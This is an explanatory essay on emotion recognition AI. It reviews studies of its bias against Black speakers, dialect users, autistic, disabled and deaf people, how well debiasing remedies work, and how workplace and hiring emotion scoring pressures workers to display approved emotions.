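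The broadband company's callers will differ from podcast guests and actors in accent, age, mood and telephone line. If the software works from transcripts, speech-to-text errors are a further problem. *CO-VADA* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in speech models, cites earlier findings that speech recognition is worse for some accents and dialects, children, elderly people and people with speech disorders. The emotion model would then score words that these callers never said. Latif and colleagues add that current systems do badly in multicultural settings, and that most face and voice systems focus on emotion at its peak. Such a model could easily miss annoyance in a caller whose community expresses it quietly.

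### The person speaking and the person mentioned

Mohammad distinguishes errors about a person who speaks or appears in a picture from errors about a person mentioned in a text. On the same call, the first kind could harm a Black caller whose ordinary speech the software classifies as angry, and the second could harm an employee if the software scores a complaint as angrier because the employee is called Latisha rather than Amanda.

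The best-known early study of the first kind is Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Rhue ran photographs of about 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than White players, even when both were smiling equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The test was small and compared only two racial groups, and Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion recognition feature.

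Svetlana Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the second kind in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). They wrote thousands of short sentences that differed only in the person mentioned, swapping "he" for "she" or a name common among African Americans for one common among White Americans. Most of the 219 systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one race or gender, and many rated the sentences with African American names as angrier. The differences were usually only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, but they could still matter to an employee whom hundreds of customers mention by name.

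Bias about the person mentioned in a sentence is much easier to test than bias against the speaker. Researchers can change the name and leave the rest of the sentence the same, so any difference in score must come from the name. They cannot change a speaker's race while keeping the voice, dialect and situation the same. Tests of bias against speakers therefore need real recordings or messages, whose labels may themselves be biased.

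### What later tests found

Khan and Stinson tested two models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on a large set of photographs balanced by apparent race. They sampled faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, and counted how many were smiling. Among the faces that looked White to annotators, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% for Black faces, 35.2% for Indian faces and 37.7% for Southeast Asian faces. The differences for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant. In the same sample, 32.7% of White faces and 51.2% of Black faces had neutral expressions.

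These figures depend partly on how often people in each group smiled in the photographs, so they don't measure how likely a model is to misread a smiling person. A group that smiled more would have worse figures even if the model misread smiles at the same rate in every group. Still, the pattern is similar to the one Rhue found seven years earlier with different models.

The results on dialect are stronger. Dorn and colleagues looked at tweets that their annotators had not marked as angry. SpanEmo, a popular model for text, wrongly labeled 25% of those with few features of African American Vernacular English as angry, and 60% of those with many. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made far fewer such errors, but it made them 2.8 times as often on tweets in the dialect, where it was also four times as likely to miss joy.

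Only three people labeled the dialect tweets, usually two per tweet. The researchers also counted any SpanEmo score of 0.05 or more as anger, a very low threshold that probably raised both of SpanEmo's rates. Neither point easily explains the gap, though. The African American annotators marked anger more readily than the others did, which should have left the models with fewer false alarms on these tweets.

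Dorn and colleagues then ran models on 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles County. The models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, with a correlation of 0.27. The tweets can't show whether people there were angrier. Either way, a city that used such a model to map public feeling couldn't tell how much of a neighbourhood's predicted anger came from its residents' mood and how much from their dialect.

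Most studies of bias in speech emotion recognition have compared men and women. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, cite several that found models more accurate for women. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, found signs of gender bias in two widely used speech models after training them on CREMA-D, whose use of actors had evidently not prevented the bias.

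General-purpose models may have absorbed stereotypes about how groups interpret events. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 written scenarios and asked it to name the emotion while playing people of different races, religions and incomes. It was less accurate when playing members of under-represented groups. When playing an Asian person, it tended to label anger, fear and sadness as shame. When playing a Black person, it often answered "anger" when the correct answer was sadness. It was least accurate when playing a low-income Black woman.

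No Asian or Black people took part, so the experiment measures the model's stereotypes, not its accuracy on real speakers. The experiment still gives the broadband company a good reason to leave a customer's race and income out of its instructions to a chatbot.

### How well the remedies work

The most obvious remedy is to balance the data. Lin and colleagues tested this on MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast clips. They skewed the training data so that, for example, men supplied twenty times as many angry clips as women, and women twenty times as many sad clips as men, then tried thirteen ways of correcting the model. The detection gap in this table is roughly the typical difference between men and women in how often the model detects an emotion that annotators heard. The prediction gap is based on how often the model predicts each emotion for men and women, whether or not the prediction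 is correct.

| Training | Detection gap | Prediction gap | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, no correction | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Skewed data, extra weight on scarce speakers | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Skewed data, discarding clips until the numbers match | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Skewed data, adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Skewed data, best method that needs no gender labels | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
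| Balanced data, no correction | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Giving extra weight to underrepresented speakers closed more than half of the detection gap but made the model noticeably less accurate. Balancing the data narrowed the gap by the same amount with a smaller loss of accuracy. On CREMA-D, the extra weight cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.17 without reducing accuracy, so the trade-off depends on the dataset. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that skewed face data made models both less accurate and less fair, in which case balancing the data improves both.

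In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the speaker's gender from the emotion model's internal signals, and the emotion model is trained to make those predictions fail. Here, the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted each emotion fell from 0.12 to 0.03, but the difference in how often it was right nearly tripled, from 0.19 to 0.52. Lin and colleagues suspect that removing the information about gender also damaged the information about emotion. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second.

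Balancing a dataset after it has been collected is hard. To build a version of AffectNet balanced by race, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had to drop two of the seven racial groups because they had too few images, and discard about three quarters of the dataset. That left 173 disgusted faces per group. Collecting new images is better, but people can't produce spontaneous expressions of disgust on request, so researchers can't simply collect a fixed number from each group.

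*CO-VADA* proposes making new examples with voice conversion, which gives a recording another speaker's voice while keeping its emotion. This works only to the extent that emotion and speaker can be separated. If two communities express irritation differently, putting one community's irritation into the other's voices creates examples of speech that seldom occurs.

Balancing a dataset also doesn't correct the labels. If annotators hear anger in the ordinary speech of Black callers, collecting more calls from Black callers gives the model more examples of the same mistake. Keeping every annotator's vote helps only if some annotators heard the call correctly. Lin and colleagues trained all their models on vote proportions instead of majority labels and still found the gender gap.

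Better training material has reduced bias in language models only slightly. Latimer, a model built on GPT, was trained further on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. In tests by Dorn and colleagues, it falsely detected anger 2.6 times as often in tweets written in African American English as in other tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. It missed joy 3.5 times as often in the dialect, compared with four times for GPT-4o-mini.

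The choice of model also affects bias. Hosseini and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on the same faces and found that some of the newer designs were the least fair, even when they were at least as accurate as the others. A developer who has corrected bias in the data therefore still has to test the finished system.

Reporting results separately for each group does not remove bias, but it helps developers and buyers see where to look for it. The type of error also needs to be reported separately. Averaged over all the emotions, GPT-4o-mini did about as well on tweets in the dialect as on the whole sample. Its precision, the share of its positive findings that were right, was 0.57 on the dialect tweets and 0.55 overall. It found 69% of the emotions present in the dialect tweets and 70% overall. Anyone who saw only these averages for each group would have concluded that the model treated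 the dialect fairly, even though it was finding too much anger and missing joy.

### Equal errors in a poor measure

Suppose the company replaces its software with a program that ignores the call and flags 30% of callers at random. It flags 30% of the angry callers and 30% of the calm ones, whatever their sex, race or age. The program is perfectly fair by the standard of equal error rates, but it is useless for detecting anger. Crawford's objection to the whole industry applies here. If a voice carries little information about what the caller feels, removing bias from the software makes it equally uninformative about everyone.

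Developers can reasonably reply that companies already use these systems, so reducing their bias helps people now. But buyers may take a fairness audit as evidence that a system's scores are meaningful, even though the audit never tested this. It makes sense to check first whether the score means anything for the intended use, and to compare groups only if it does.

A system that works can also have equal error rates across groups and still have unequal consequences. Suppose it flags 60% of angry callers and 10% of the others in every region. In one region, where the company has charged people twice, 20% of callers are angry, compared with 5% in another. Because the base rates differ, a flag is right 60% of the time in the first region and 24% of the time in the second.

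To make the flags equally trustworthy in both regions, the company would have to accept error rates that differ between them. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues note that some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so someone has to choose among them based on whom each kind of mistake would hurt. The company might care most about failing to flag angry callers if a flag leads to an apology, but false flags matter more if they go on the caller's record.

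### Sorting people into groups

The most effective corrections, like any test for bias, require knowing which group each person belongs to. In the podcast experiment, the best method that used gender labels cut the detection gap to 0.08, while the best method without them cut it only to 0.18. A company that refuses to collect such sensitive data about its callers therefore gives up the best way to test its software for bias and to correct it.

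Researchers often use software to guess the gender and race of people in a dataset, and the guesses can conflict. Using one program, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found about as many women as men in AffectNet. Using another, Hosseini and colleagues found roughly three men for every two women across AffectNet and three much smaller datasets. These results are hard to reconcile. Both programs also allow only two genders and a handful of races, so some people have no correct category.

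Mohammad warns that repeated comparisons of this kind can reinforce social categories by encouraging people to believe that the groups differ by nature in how they feel. A finding that software rates Black speakers as angrier can lead people to believe that Black speakers are angrier. He wants researchers to explain that race is a social construct with real effects on people's lives. He also asks them to let people describe themselves, but notes that later researchers often merge or ignore those descriptions.

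Dividing a dataset into finer categories leaves many of them with little data. Hosseini and colleagues sorted their faces into 336 combinations of emotion, age, gender and race, and found a large share of the images in eight of them. Even if a developer has 50 test clips from older Black women, for example, and the model labels 80% of them correctly, its true accuracy for that group could be about 11 percentage points higher or lower because of sampling error alone. Developers are therefore least able to check how their models treat people who belong to several small groups.

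Developers can sometimes test by dialect instead of race, much as they can test face recognition by skin tone. Dorn and colleagues, for example, scored each tweet for features of the dialect, such as "she a nurse" for "she is a nurse". This makes sense because the models were misreading the dialect, which some African Americans do not use and some other people do. But the average score also had a correlation of 0.68 with the racial make-up of the author's neighbourhood, so a company that used the score to check its software for bias could also use it to guess which of its customers are Black.

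## Whether it can serve people who express emotion differently

Mohammad observes that most research on emotion recognition has assumed that users are much alike. It has largely ignored neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from most people's, as with autism or ADHD. Illness and disability cause similar problems. If the broadband company's software learned to recognize anger from people who show it in the usual way, it may misread a caller with Parkinson's disease, even if the developers balanced their data by race, gender and age.

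### Feeling, showing and being read

Some people feel much as others do but cannot show it on their faces. In facial paralysis, nerve damage weakens or stops the muscles, usually on one side of the face. *Abnormal Emotional Processing and Emotional Experience* compared 16 people with facial paralysis to 17 without it, and those with paralysis rated pleasant pictures more positively. The groups were small, but the result does not support the idea that a still face means weak feelings. However, according to earlier research cited in *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*, observers see negative emotions in people with facial paralysis even when those people smile, and trust them less.

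Parkinson's disease also reduces facial movement. For *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, researchers filmed 24 people with Parkinson's, 24 with Alzheimer's and 24 healthy people as they posed six emotions. Fifteen raters correctly identified fewer of the patients' emotions than the healthy people's, but were just as confident in their answers.

Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own emotions, may also make people's faces less expressive. In *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder* (2016), Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham showed emotional film clips to autistic and non-autistic children and measured their expressions with software. Children with more alexithymic traits showed less facial expression, while autistic traits made no clear difference.

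Depression changes people's feelings and may also change how they show them. A flat voice on the phone could come from low mood, Parkinson's disease or the caller's ordinary way of talking, and software that analyzes only one call has no good way to tell which.

Deaf signers have the opposite problem, because their faces convey more than emotion. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows mark a yes/no question and puffed cheeks can indicate intensity (Chua, Fang and colleagues, *EmoSign*, 2025). Software trained on hearing people might label a deaf customer "surprised" when she asked whether her bill was right. Signers also convey emotion through the size and speed of their signs, which a system that analyses only faces would miss.

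### The double empathy problem

Psychologists have often tested how well autistic people read other people's faces, but much less often how well other people read theirs. A review of research published between 1967 and 2017 found only 37 articles on autistic people's own facial expressions, according to *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?*.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that psychologists had described only one side of what he called the "double empathy problem". When two people experience the world very differently, he wrote, each has trouble understanding the other, yet people usually blame a lack of empathy in the autistic person. Non-autistic people seldom notice their own difficulty, because most people they meet express themselves in familiar ways. Autistic people have to learn how the majority behaves to get by.

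Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, tested how well autistic and non-autistic people recognize expressions from both groups. They took pictures of 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions. Then 14 autistic and 13 non-autistic viewers saw each face for 0.8 seconds and picked one of the six emotions. Viewers identified 54% of the non-autistic expressions and 51% of the autistic ones, where guessing would give 17%. They were about equally confident in their answers for both groups.

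That gap is small, but the conditions favoured the posers, who were trying to be understood and had nothing else to focus on. Brewer and colleagues expect the gap to be larger in conversation.

The experiment supports Milton on one point, since non-autistic viewers misread autistic faces more often than non-autistic ones. But autistic viewers read autistic faces no better than non-autistic viewers did. They should have done better if autistic people shared a way of expressing emotion. The few autistic viewers who saw pictures of themselves identified 63% of their own expressions, compared with 50% of other autistic people's. Brewer and colleagues concluded that autistic people's expressions probably differ from the norm in ways particular to each person.

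Later work did find differences that autistic participants shared. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) made nearly 4,900 recordings of facial movements from 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. They transferred the movements to one standard face so that the shape of people's features would not affect the comparison. They also allowed for alexithymia, which is severe in about half of autistic people, according to figures that Brewer and colleagues cite. Autistic participants showed anger more with the mouth and less with the eyebrows, and their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes. The researchers suggest that the two groups are, in effect, using different languages of facial expression.

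The difference in smiles could cause trouble for software and its developers. When Khan and Stinson checked face datasets for posed expressions, for example, they treated a smile without raised cheeks as a sign of posing. By that rule, an autistic person's ordinary smile could look posed.

If autistic people's expressions differ from other people's in mostly the same ways, developers can collect expressions from autistic people and train a model on them. If the differences are mostly individual, such a model would still misread many autistic people, and the software would have to learn each person's expressions separately, which would mean recording each person for a long time. The two studies are compatible, because groups can differ on average while their members also differ greatly from one another. Neither study is large enough to show which kind of difference matters more.

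### When the majority supplies the labels

Annotators who find a group's expressions hard to read will produce worse labels for them, and the usual ways of cleaning data can hide this. In *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful facial expressions* (2020), Grossard, Dapogny and colleagues filmed 36 autistic children and 157 other children making happy, angry, sad and neutral faces. Adult judges scored each video from 0 to 10 for how recognisable and believable the emotion was. Agreement between the judges was about 0.8 for the autistic children and 0.93 for the others, where 1 is perfect agreement.

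The researchers then trained their model only on images that scored above 7. This kept 49% of the images of non-autistic children and 41% of those of autistic children. The model therefore learned from the autistic children's expressions that the judges found easiest to read. Even so, it often confused autistic children's anger with happiness. The judges belonged to the research team and knew which children were autistic, which may have influenced their scores.

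Some researchers deliberately choose annotators from the majority group. *Labeling images with facial emotion and the potential for pediatric healthcare* used two raters without clinical training to label autistic children's faces. The goal was to build tools that help children communicate with their peers, and an expression that only clinicians understand would not serve that goal. This is a sensible way to predict how a child will come across to others.

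High accuracy on such labels means the software reproduces the majority's reading, including its mistakes. *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults* found that FaceReader, a commercial program, classified expressions about as well as non-autistic adults did, and warned against treating its output as objective. Mohammad recommends inviting annotators to say whether they are neurodivergent and publishing the totals. Buyers could then see whose judgements the software was trained on, but the labels would not change.

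### Tests of the software

Commercial systems have done poorly on autistic children. *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism* (Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Sighthound on videos of 21 children acting out emotions in a phone game. The best product matched two human raters on 60% of 2,602 frames. The raters had labelled 54% of the frames neutral, so a program that labelled every frame neutral would have matched them nearly as often. No product recognised more than 6 of the 51 angry frames or 10 of the 69 disgusted ones.

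Autism may not explain all of these errors, since the test included no non-autistic children. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) found that five models trained on adults all did worse on children's natural expressions than on posed faces and tended to mistake an open mouth for surprise. Further training can help, and *Hugging Rain Man* (2024) found that without it, a model trained on adult faces measured autistic children's facial movements poorly. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reported that a system adapted to autistic children agreed with experts' labels 90% of the time, though the experts may also have misread the children.

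Software scores higher on easier tasks. In *Identification of smile events using automated facial expression recognition* (Dotzer, Kachel and colleagues, 2025), it detected 96% of smiles in children being assessed for autism. But a researcher had picked clips with clear expressions and visible faces, and only one of the nine children turned out to be autistic.

Retraining seems to help a good deal with facial paralysis, where the disability has a common physical cause. In *A novel facial emotion recognition method for stress inference*, Xu, Yan and colleagues collected expressions of six emotions from 45 patients. A model trained on healthy faces classified 24% of these expressions correctly, not much better than guessing. Further training on patients' faces raised this to 67%. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* notes that the retrained model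 reached 72% for mild paralysis and 62% for severe.

Emotion scores can also miss changes that matter to patients. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients* (Müller, Zeier and colleagues, 2025) used FaceReader on 11 patients before and after injections that relax overactive facial muscles. The patients' faces became more symmetrical and their social well-being improved, but none of their emotion scores changed significantly. The injections may have reduced the movements that the program measures, although with 11 patients the study could easily have missed a modest change.

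Errors can arise before the software classifies emotion, when it locates the eyes, mouth and other facial features. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tested seven programs that perform this step, using images of 42 older people with dementia and 44 without. All seven did worse on the people with dementia. One located the features accurately enough in 92% of images of people without dementia and 70% of images of people with it. Retraining improved results for both groups but did not close the gap.

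The worst result comes from sign language. For *Emotion Recognition in Signers*, Funakoshi and Zhu (2025) filmed two deaf actors each signing 78 sentences in Japanese Sign Language with each of seven emotions, which gave 1,092 clips. A model trained on people who do not sign identified the emotion correctly 7.4% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

The researchers then trained the model on videos of British Sign Language interpreters, with emotion labels that other software had inferred from the subtitles. Its accuracy rose to 15%. It reached 23% when the model was given only the two seconds after each sentence, when the actors were no longer using their faces for grammar. Adding data on hand movements to the full clips gave 25%.

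One of the two signers classified 70 of the other's clips and scored 78 out of 100, compared with 58 for someone who did not sign. So the emotion was visible to someone who knew the language, at least in acted clips from two people.

*Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech* (2026) summarises research that has found unusually varied pitch in some autistic speakers and unusually flat pitch in others. A model that associates varied pitch with excitement could overestimate the excitement of some autistic callers and underestimate that of others. These errors might partly cancel out in the average for autistic callers as a group.

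The Parkinson's study used human raters. None of these tests covered people with depression, and none tested software on autistic adults in real job interviews or customer calls.

### A job interview

Suppose the broadband company scores 600 applicants for "enthusiasm" from recorded interviews and hires the 40 with the highest scores. If non-autistic applicants' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, an applicant needs a score of about 0.65 to be hired, which roughly 6.7% of non-autistic applicants reach.

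Now suppose the autistic applicants are just as enthusiastic, but the software scores them 0.05 lower on average because some of them look away while they think. Only about 2.3% of them reach 0.65, so an autistic applicant is about a third as likely to be hired as other applicants. The small difference in scores has a larger effect on their relative chances because the cut-off is strict. If the company instead passed the top half of applicants to a second round, 50% of the other applicants and 31% of the autistic applicants would get through.

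The 0.05 is invented, but researchers have warned of this kind of error. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) cites earlier work on hiring systems that may interpret a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence. The company could correct for the difference only if it knew which applicants were autistic. Some autistic applicants have never been diagnosed, and others have good reasons not to tell an employer.

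An autistic applicant who knows about the score may try to mask, which means hiding autistic traits or copying non-autistic behaviour. She might look steadily at the camera and rehearse a broader smile. In *"Putting on My Best Normal"* (2017), Laura Hull and colleagues asked 92 autistic adults about such behaviour, and many described it as exhausting. Masking would also distract her from her answers. If it got her the job, she might feel she had to keep it up on every shift.

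### Tools that help autistic people read others

Software can also help autistic people recognise other people's expressions, instead of analysing their own. Kalantarian and colleagues had earlier helped to develop a system for Google Glass, a small computer worn like spectacles, that recognises a conversation partner's expression and tells the child wearing it what the emotion is. This is easier for existing software because most of the faces it analyses belong to non-autistic people like those in its training data.

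Catalin Voss and colleagues published a randomised trial of the system in 2019 with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. All of the children continued their usual therapy, and 40 also used the glasses at home for six weeks. The children with the glasses gained about 4.6 points more than the others on a scale of social skills with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The other three main measures showed no significant benefit. Parents supplied the ratings and knew whether their child had the glasses, which may have made them more optimistic. The trial also cannot separate the effect of emotion recognition from that of regular practice with a parent.

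In *Automating Autism* (2020), Os Keyes argued that AI research often treats autistic people as objects of study and correction, with little authority over how others describe them. Cynthia Bennett and Keyes argued in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) that making a system fairer can leave the power behind it unchanged. In one of their examples, software that diagnosed autism equally accurately in girls and boys would not change what doctors and schools can do to a child after a diagnosis.

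The same criticism applies to the glasses, which train an autistic child to read non-autistic faces but do nothing to help non-autistic people understand her. If Milton is right that the misunderstanding is mutual, the glasses address only half of the problem and suggest to the child that she is at fault. When the annotators also come from the majority, the emotion labeled "correct" is the one most people would see.

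Even if other people ought to learn to understand children who express emotion differently, a child who wants to know whether a classmate is joking has to deal with that classmate now. Like learning a second language, learning to read classmates' expressions need not imply that anything is wrong with the child's own. Much depends on how adults present the tool and whether the child can refuse it, which a seven-year-old often cannot.

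Autistic adults can choose for themselves, and some like general-purpose models. In *"It's the Only Thing I Can Trust"* (2024), JiWoong Jang and colleagues had 11 autistic adults ask for advice about their own social difficulties at work. The participants strongly preferred a chatbot based on GPT-4 to a human adviser whose identity the researchers had disguised. A coach who helps autistic job seekers thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable. The participants may have valued being able to ask without embarrassment, which is a benefit even when the advice is mediocre, but they could have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

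Milton's argument is also a reason to build tools that help others understand people who express emotion differently. Software could learn that an employee looks away when she is concentrating, and explain this to her manager. But it would have to watch her closely to learn this, and she could tell her manager the same thing in a short note.

### What participation has changed

In his ethics sheet, Mohammad recommends participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to shape it. He cites the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us".

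Before Keating and colleagues began recording faces, autistic people advised them to split the session into shorter blocks, let participants sit or stand, and warn participants that they would need to remove their glasses. These practical changes made the study easier to take part in and perhaps improved its data, since tired people pose less well.

Participation can also change who decides what an expression means. Three Deaf signers provided all the labels in *EmoSign* and described the cues they had used. Their knowledge of sign language grammar did not remove the ambiguity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement averaged 0.59 over all the labels and only 0.37 for anger, so Chua and colleagues had to combine conflicting judgements.

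People have more influence if developers consult them before deciding to build anything. If asked how to improve the broadband company's interviews, autistic applicants might well request written questions in advance and no enthusiasm score.

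## Whether being scored makes people express emotion in approved ways

If the broadband company keeps its enthusiasm score anyway, applicants have a reason to sound enthusiastic in whatever way the software recognises. If it also scores staff calls, the people it hires will have the same reason on every shift. Critics worry that such scoring, repeated over millions of interviews and calls, will push people towards a few approved ways of showing emotion.

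### From a score to a norm

Mohammad describes this problem in the fourteenth consideration of his ethics sheet, on norms of expression, which are shared expectations about which outward signs of emotion are normal or proper. Developers train a system on a limited set of expressions, so someone who shows joy in another way gets the wrong label and may conclude that something is wrong with how she shows it.

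Mohammad compares emotion recognition systems to films, especially animated ones. Bad films give their characters a few stock expressions, while good ones explore how varied and subtle expression can be. An influential film of either kind shows audiences around the world what is supposedly normal. It can crowd out other groups' ways of expressing emotion, or it can reassure people that their own way is fine. By the same reasoning, a system that recognised a wide range of expressions might do some good. He doesn't expect any system to recognise them all, but he wants developers to avoid systematic gaps.

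The comparison with animated films is imperfect because a film shows people a face they can copy, whereas a score such as "enthusiasm 0.3" gives an applicant no example to follow. But applicants have a stronger reason to change their expressions, since a low score could lose them a job and film viewers face no such penalty.

The full argument has four steps:

1. A system recognises some expressions of an emotion and misses others.
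2. People learn which expressions count.
3. Where the score has consequences, they adopt those expressions.
4. New recordings then contain more of the approved expressions, and developers train later systems on them.

The first two steps of the argument are enough to support the weak claim that these systems signal to people what is normal. The strong claim, that the range of human expression narrows, also requires people to change how they express themselves and keep the habit when nobody is scoring them.

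There is already good evidence that systems miss some expressions. For example, GPT-4o-mini missed joy far more often in tweets written in African American English. The evidence for the later steps comes mostly from workplaces.

### Emotional labour

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in 1979 for managing one's feelings, and how one shows them, as part of a paid job. Her best-known example is the flight attendant, who has to smile at rude passengers because the smile is part of what the airline sells. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which a worker changes only what she shows, from deep acting, in which she tries to feel the required emotion. She thought workers who did this constantly could become estranged from their own feelings.

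Surface acting also gives workers some privacy. A call-centre agent who sounds cheerful can keep her boredom to herself, and her employer still gets the cheerful voice it pays for. Software marketed as detecting felt emotion threatens this arrangement, because the agent may think that sounding cheerful is no longer enough.

### Software that grades tone and friendliness

Some call centres use software that coaches agents while they talk to customers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which relied on a 2019 *New York Times* article, these systems grade calls and prompt workers to sound happier or be more empathetic. Agents can learn from these prompts what the software counts.

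The Japanese supermarket chain AEON announced in 2024 that it would use a system called Mr Smile in about 240 shops to rate employees' expressions and the tone of their greetings. The company reported that service attitude had improved by up to 1.6 times in a three-month trial. Staff may have become friendlier or just learned what the software measures. Collecting customers' opinions separately would help to show which happened.

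Burger King is testing Patty, a headset assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, in 500 American restaurants. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that Patty can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Burger King told her that Patty was for coaching and was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". The Jerusalem Post describes a friendliness assessment for each location, while Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* reports that Patty scores individual workers. The difference may matter less than it seems, since a manager whose restaurant gets a low score knows who was on shift.

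Counting polite words is not emotion recognition, because a worker can say "thank you" while sounding miserable and still get credit. But Burger King is also working on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*, which would bring Patty much closer to scoring emotion.

Other fast-food systems go further. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes an app that judges how warmly workers greet customers. *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (QSR Web, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that some systems score and rank individual workers, which can affect their scheduling, discipline and job security. Because these systems also track speed and sales, workers may gain more by hurrying than by smiling.

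### What monitored workers describe

The most detailed evidence on how workers respond comes from 15 interviews that Roemmich and colleagues conducted in 2021. Six participants knew that their employers used emotion AI on them: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research and development associate.

One of the customer service representatives said that when the software rated her as not perky enough, she got a whispered prompt: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" The teacher's employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons and used the results to assess her performance. She learned to control her expression and lower her voice so that the software would not detect stress or disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Her employer told teachers that they were not expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired.

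The teacher's employer told her which expressions were acceptable, her job depended on them, and she changed her behaviour. She was also hiding her opinion of the lesson plan. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that workers may perform emotional labour to protect their privacy as well as to satisfy their employers. If so, even workers who resent the monitoring have a reason to adopt the approved expressions.

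Some participants described effects on what they felt as well as what they showed. The teacher felt she was not allowed to be angry at work, even inwardly, when teenagers told her she looked fat. The healthcare aide found the pressure not to feel certain things "overwhelming". This can happen even if the software can't detect what workers feel, as long as they believe it can.

The burden was heavier for some workers than for others. The healthcare aide and the representative who got the whispered prompts were both Black women who had to stay positive with racist patients or customers while software monitored them. The aide also described a pregnant colleague whose employer complained that she was not warm enough with patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain her mood. Her employer told her to improve or quit. She tried to improve but eventually left.

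These accounts show that scoring can lead people to change how they express emotion, but six people are too few to establish how often this happens or how long it lasts. The researchers also relied on participants' descriptions of their employers' tools, so some of the software may have worked differently than the workers thought. These workers all had human managers too, who might have demanded the same cheerfulness without the software.

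### What other workers expect to do

*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, a larger study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, analysed written answers from 395 American adults who were asked to imagine being monitored. Of these, 289 came from a sample designed to match the national population by age, sex and race. The other 106 came from an additional sample of people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness.

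Participants first rated how comfortable they would be with 28 uses of emotion AI at work, such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described the benefits and risks in their own words. Thirty participants (about 7.6%) wrote that they would change their behaviour or feelings to meet the system's standards. One would "fake a smile" to keep her mental state from her employer. A disabled participant expected to spend enormous energy on masking, even when alone in the office. Another 14 (3.5%) said they would refuse, for instance by quitting.

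The 7.6% figure probably underestimates how many people expect to conform, because the survey had no direct question about how they would behave and the figure includes only people who raised the subject unprompted. It is also a poor estimate of how many would actually conform. People who need to keep their jobs may end up faking a smile whatever they wrote in a survey, and some who planned to fake one may stop after a week.

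About 8% of participants expected monitoring to make their work worse. Andalibi, who worked on both studies, explains in an article from the University of Michigan School of Information that workers may be distracted by trying to get favourable readings from the system. An employer that scores friendliness could therefore make workers sound friendlier but serve customers less well.

### Job applicants

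Applicants have more reason to perform emotion than employees do, because they may have only one recording to make an impression. But they usually get no feedback, so it is harder for them to learn what works than for an employee who is prompted after every flat sentence. A rejected applicant may never find out whether her voice affected the decision.

Applicants and the people who coach them therefore have to guess which qualities will score well. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, examined such guesses in twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, than people who expected a human assessor. They did this because they assumed that AI values analytical qualities.

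This is good experimental evidence that people change how they present themselves when they expect a machine to judge them. However, the studies covered AI assessment in general and mostly measured how people described themselves, so they don't show what people do with their faces and voices. They also suggest that people's idea of the approved style may come more from popular beliefs about AI than from the software. An applicant who thinks AI rewards unemotional reasoning might suppress the enthusiasm that the broadband company's software looks for.

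Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) found that companies selling emotion AI for hiring present it as supremely capable of solving employers' problems. Applicants who believe such claims may perform for a system that is much cruder than they think. HireVue stopped analysing faces in 2021, but an applicant who doesn't know this may still hold a smile for the whole interview.

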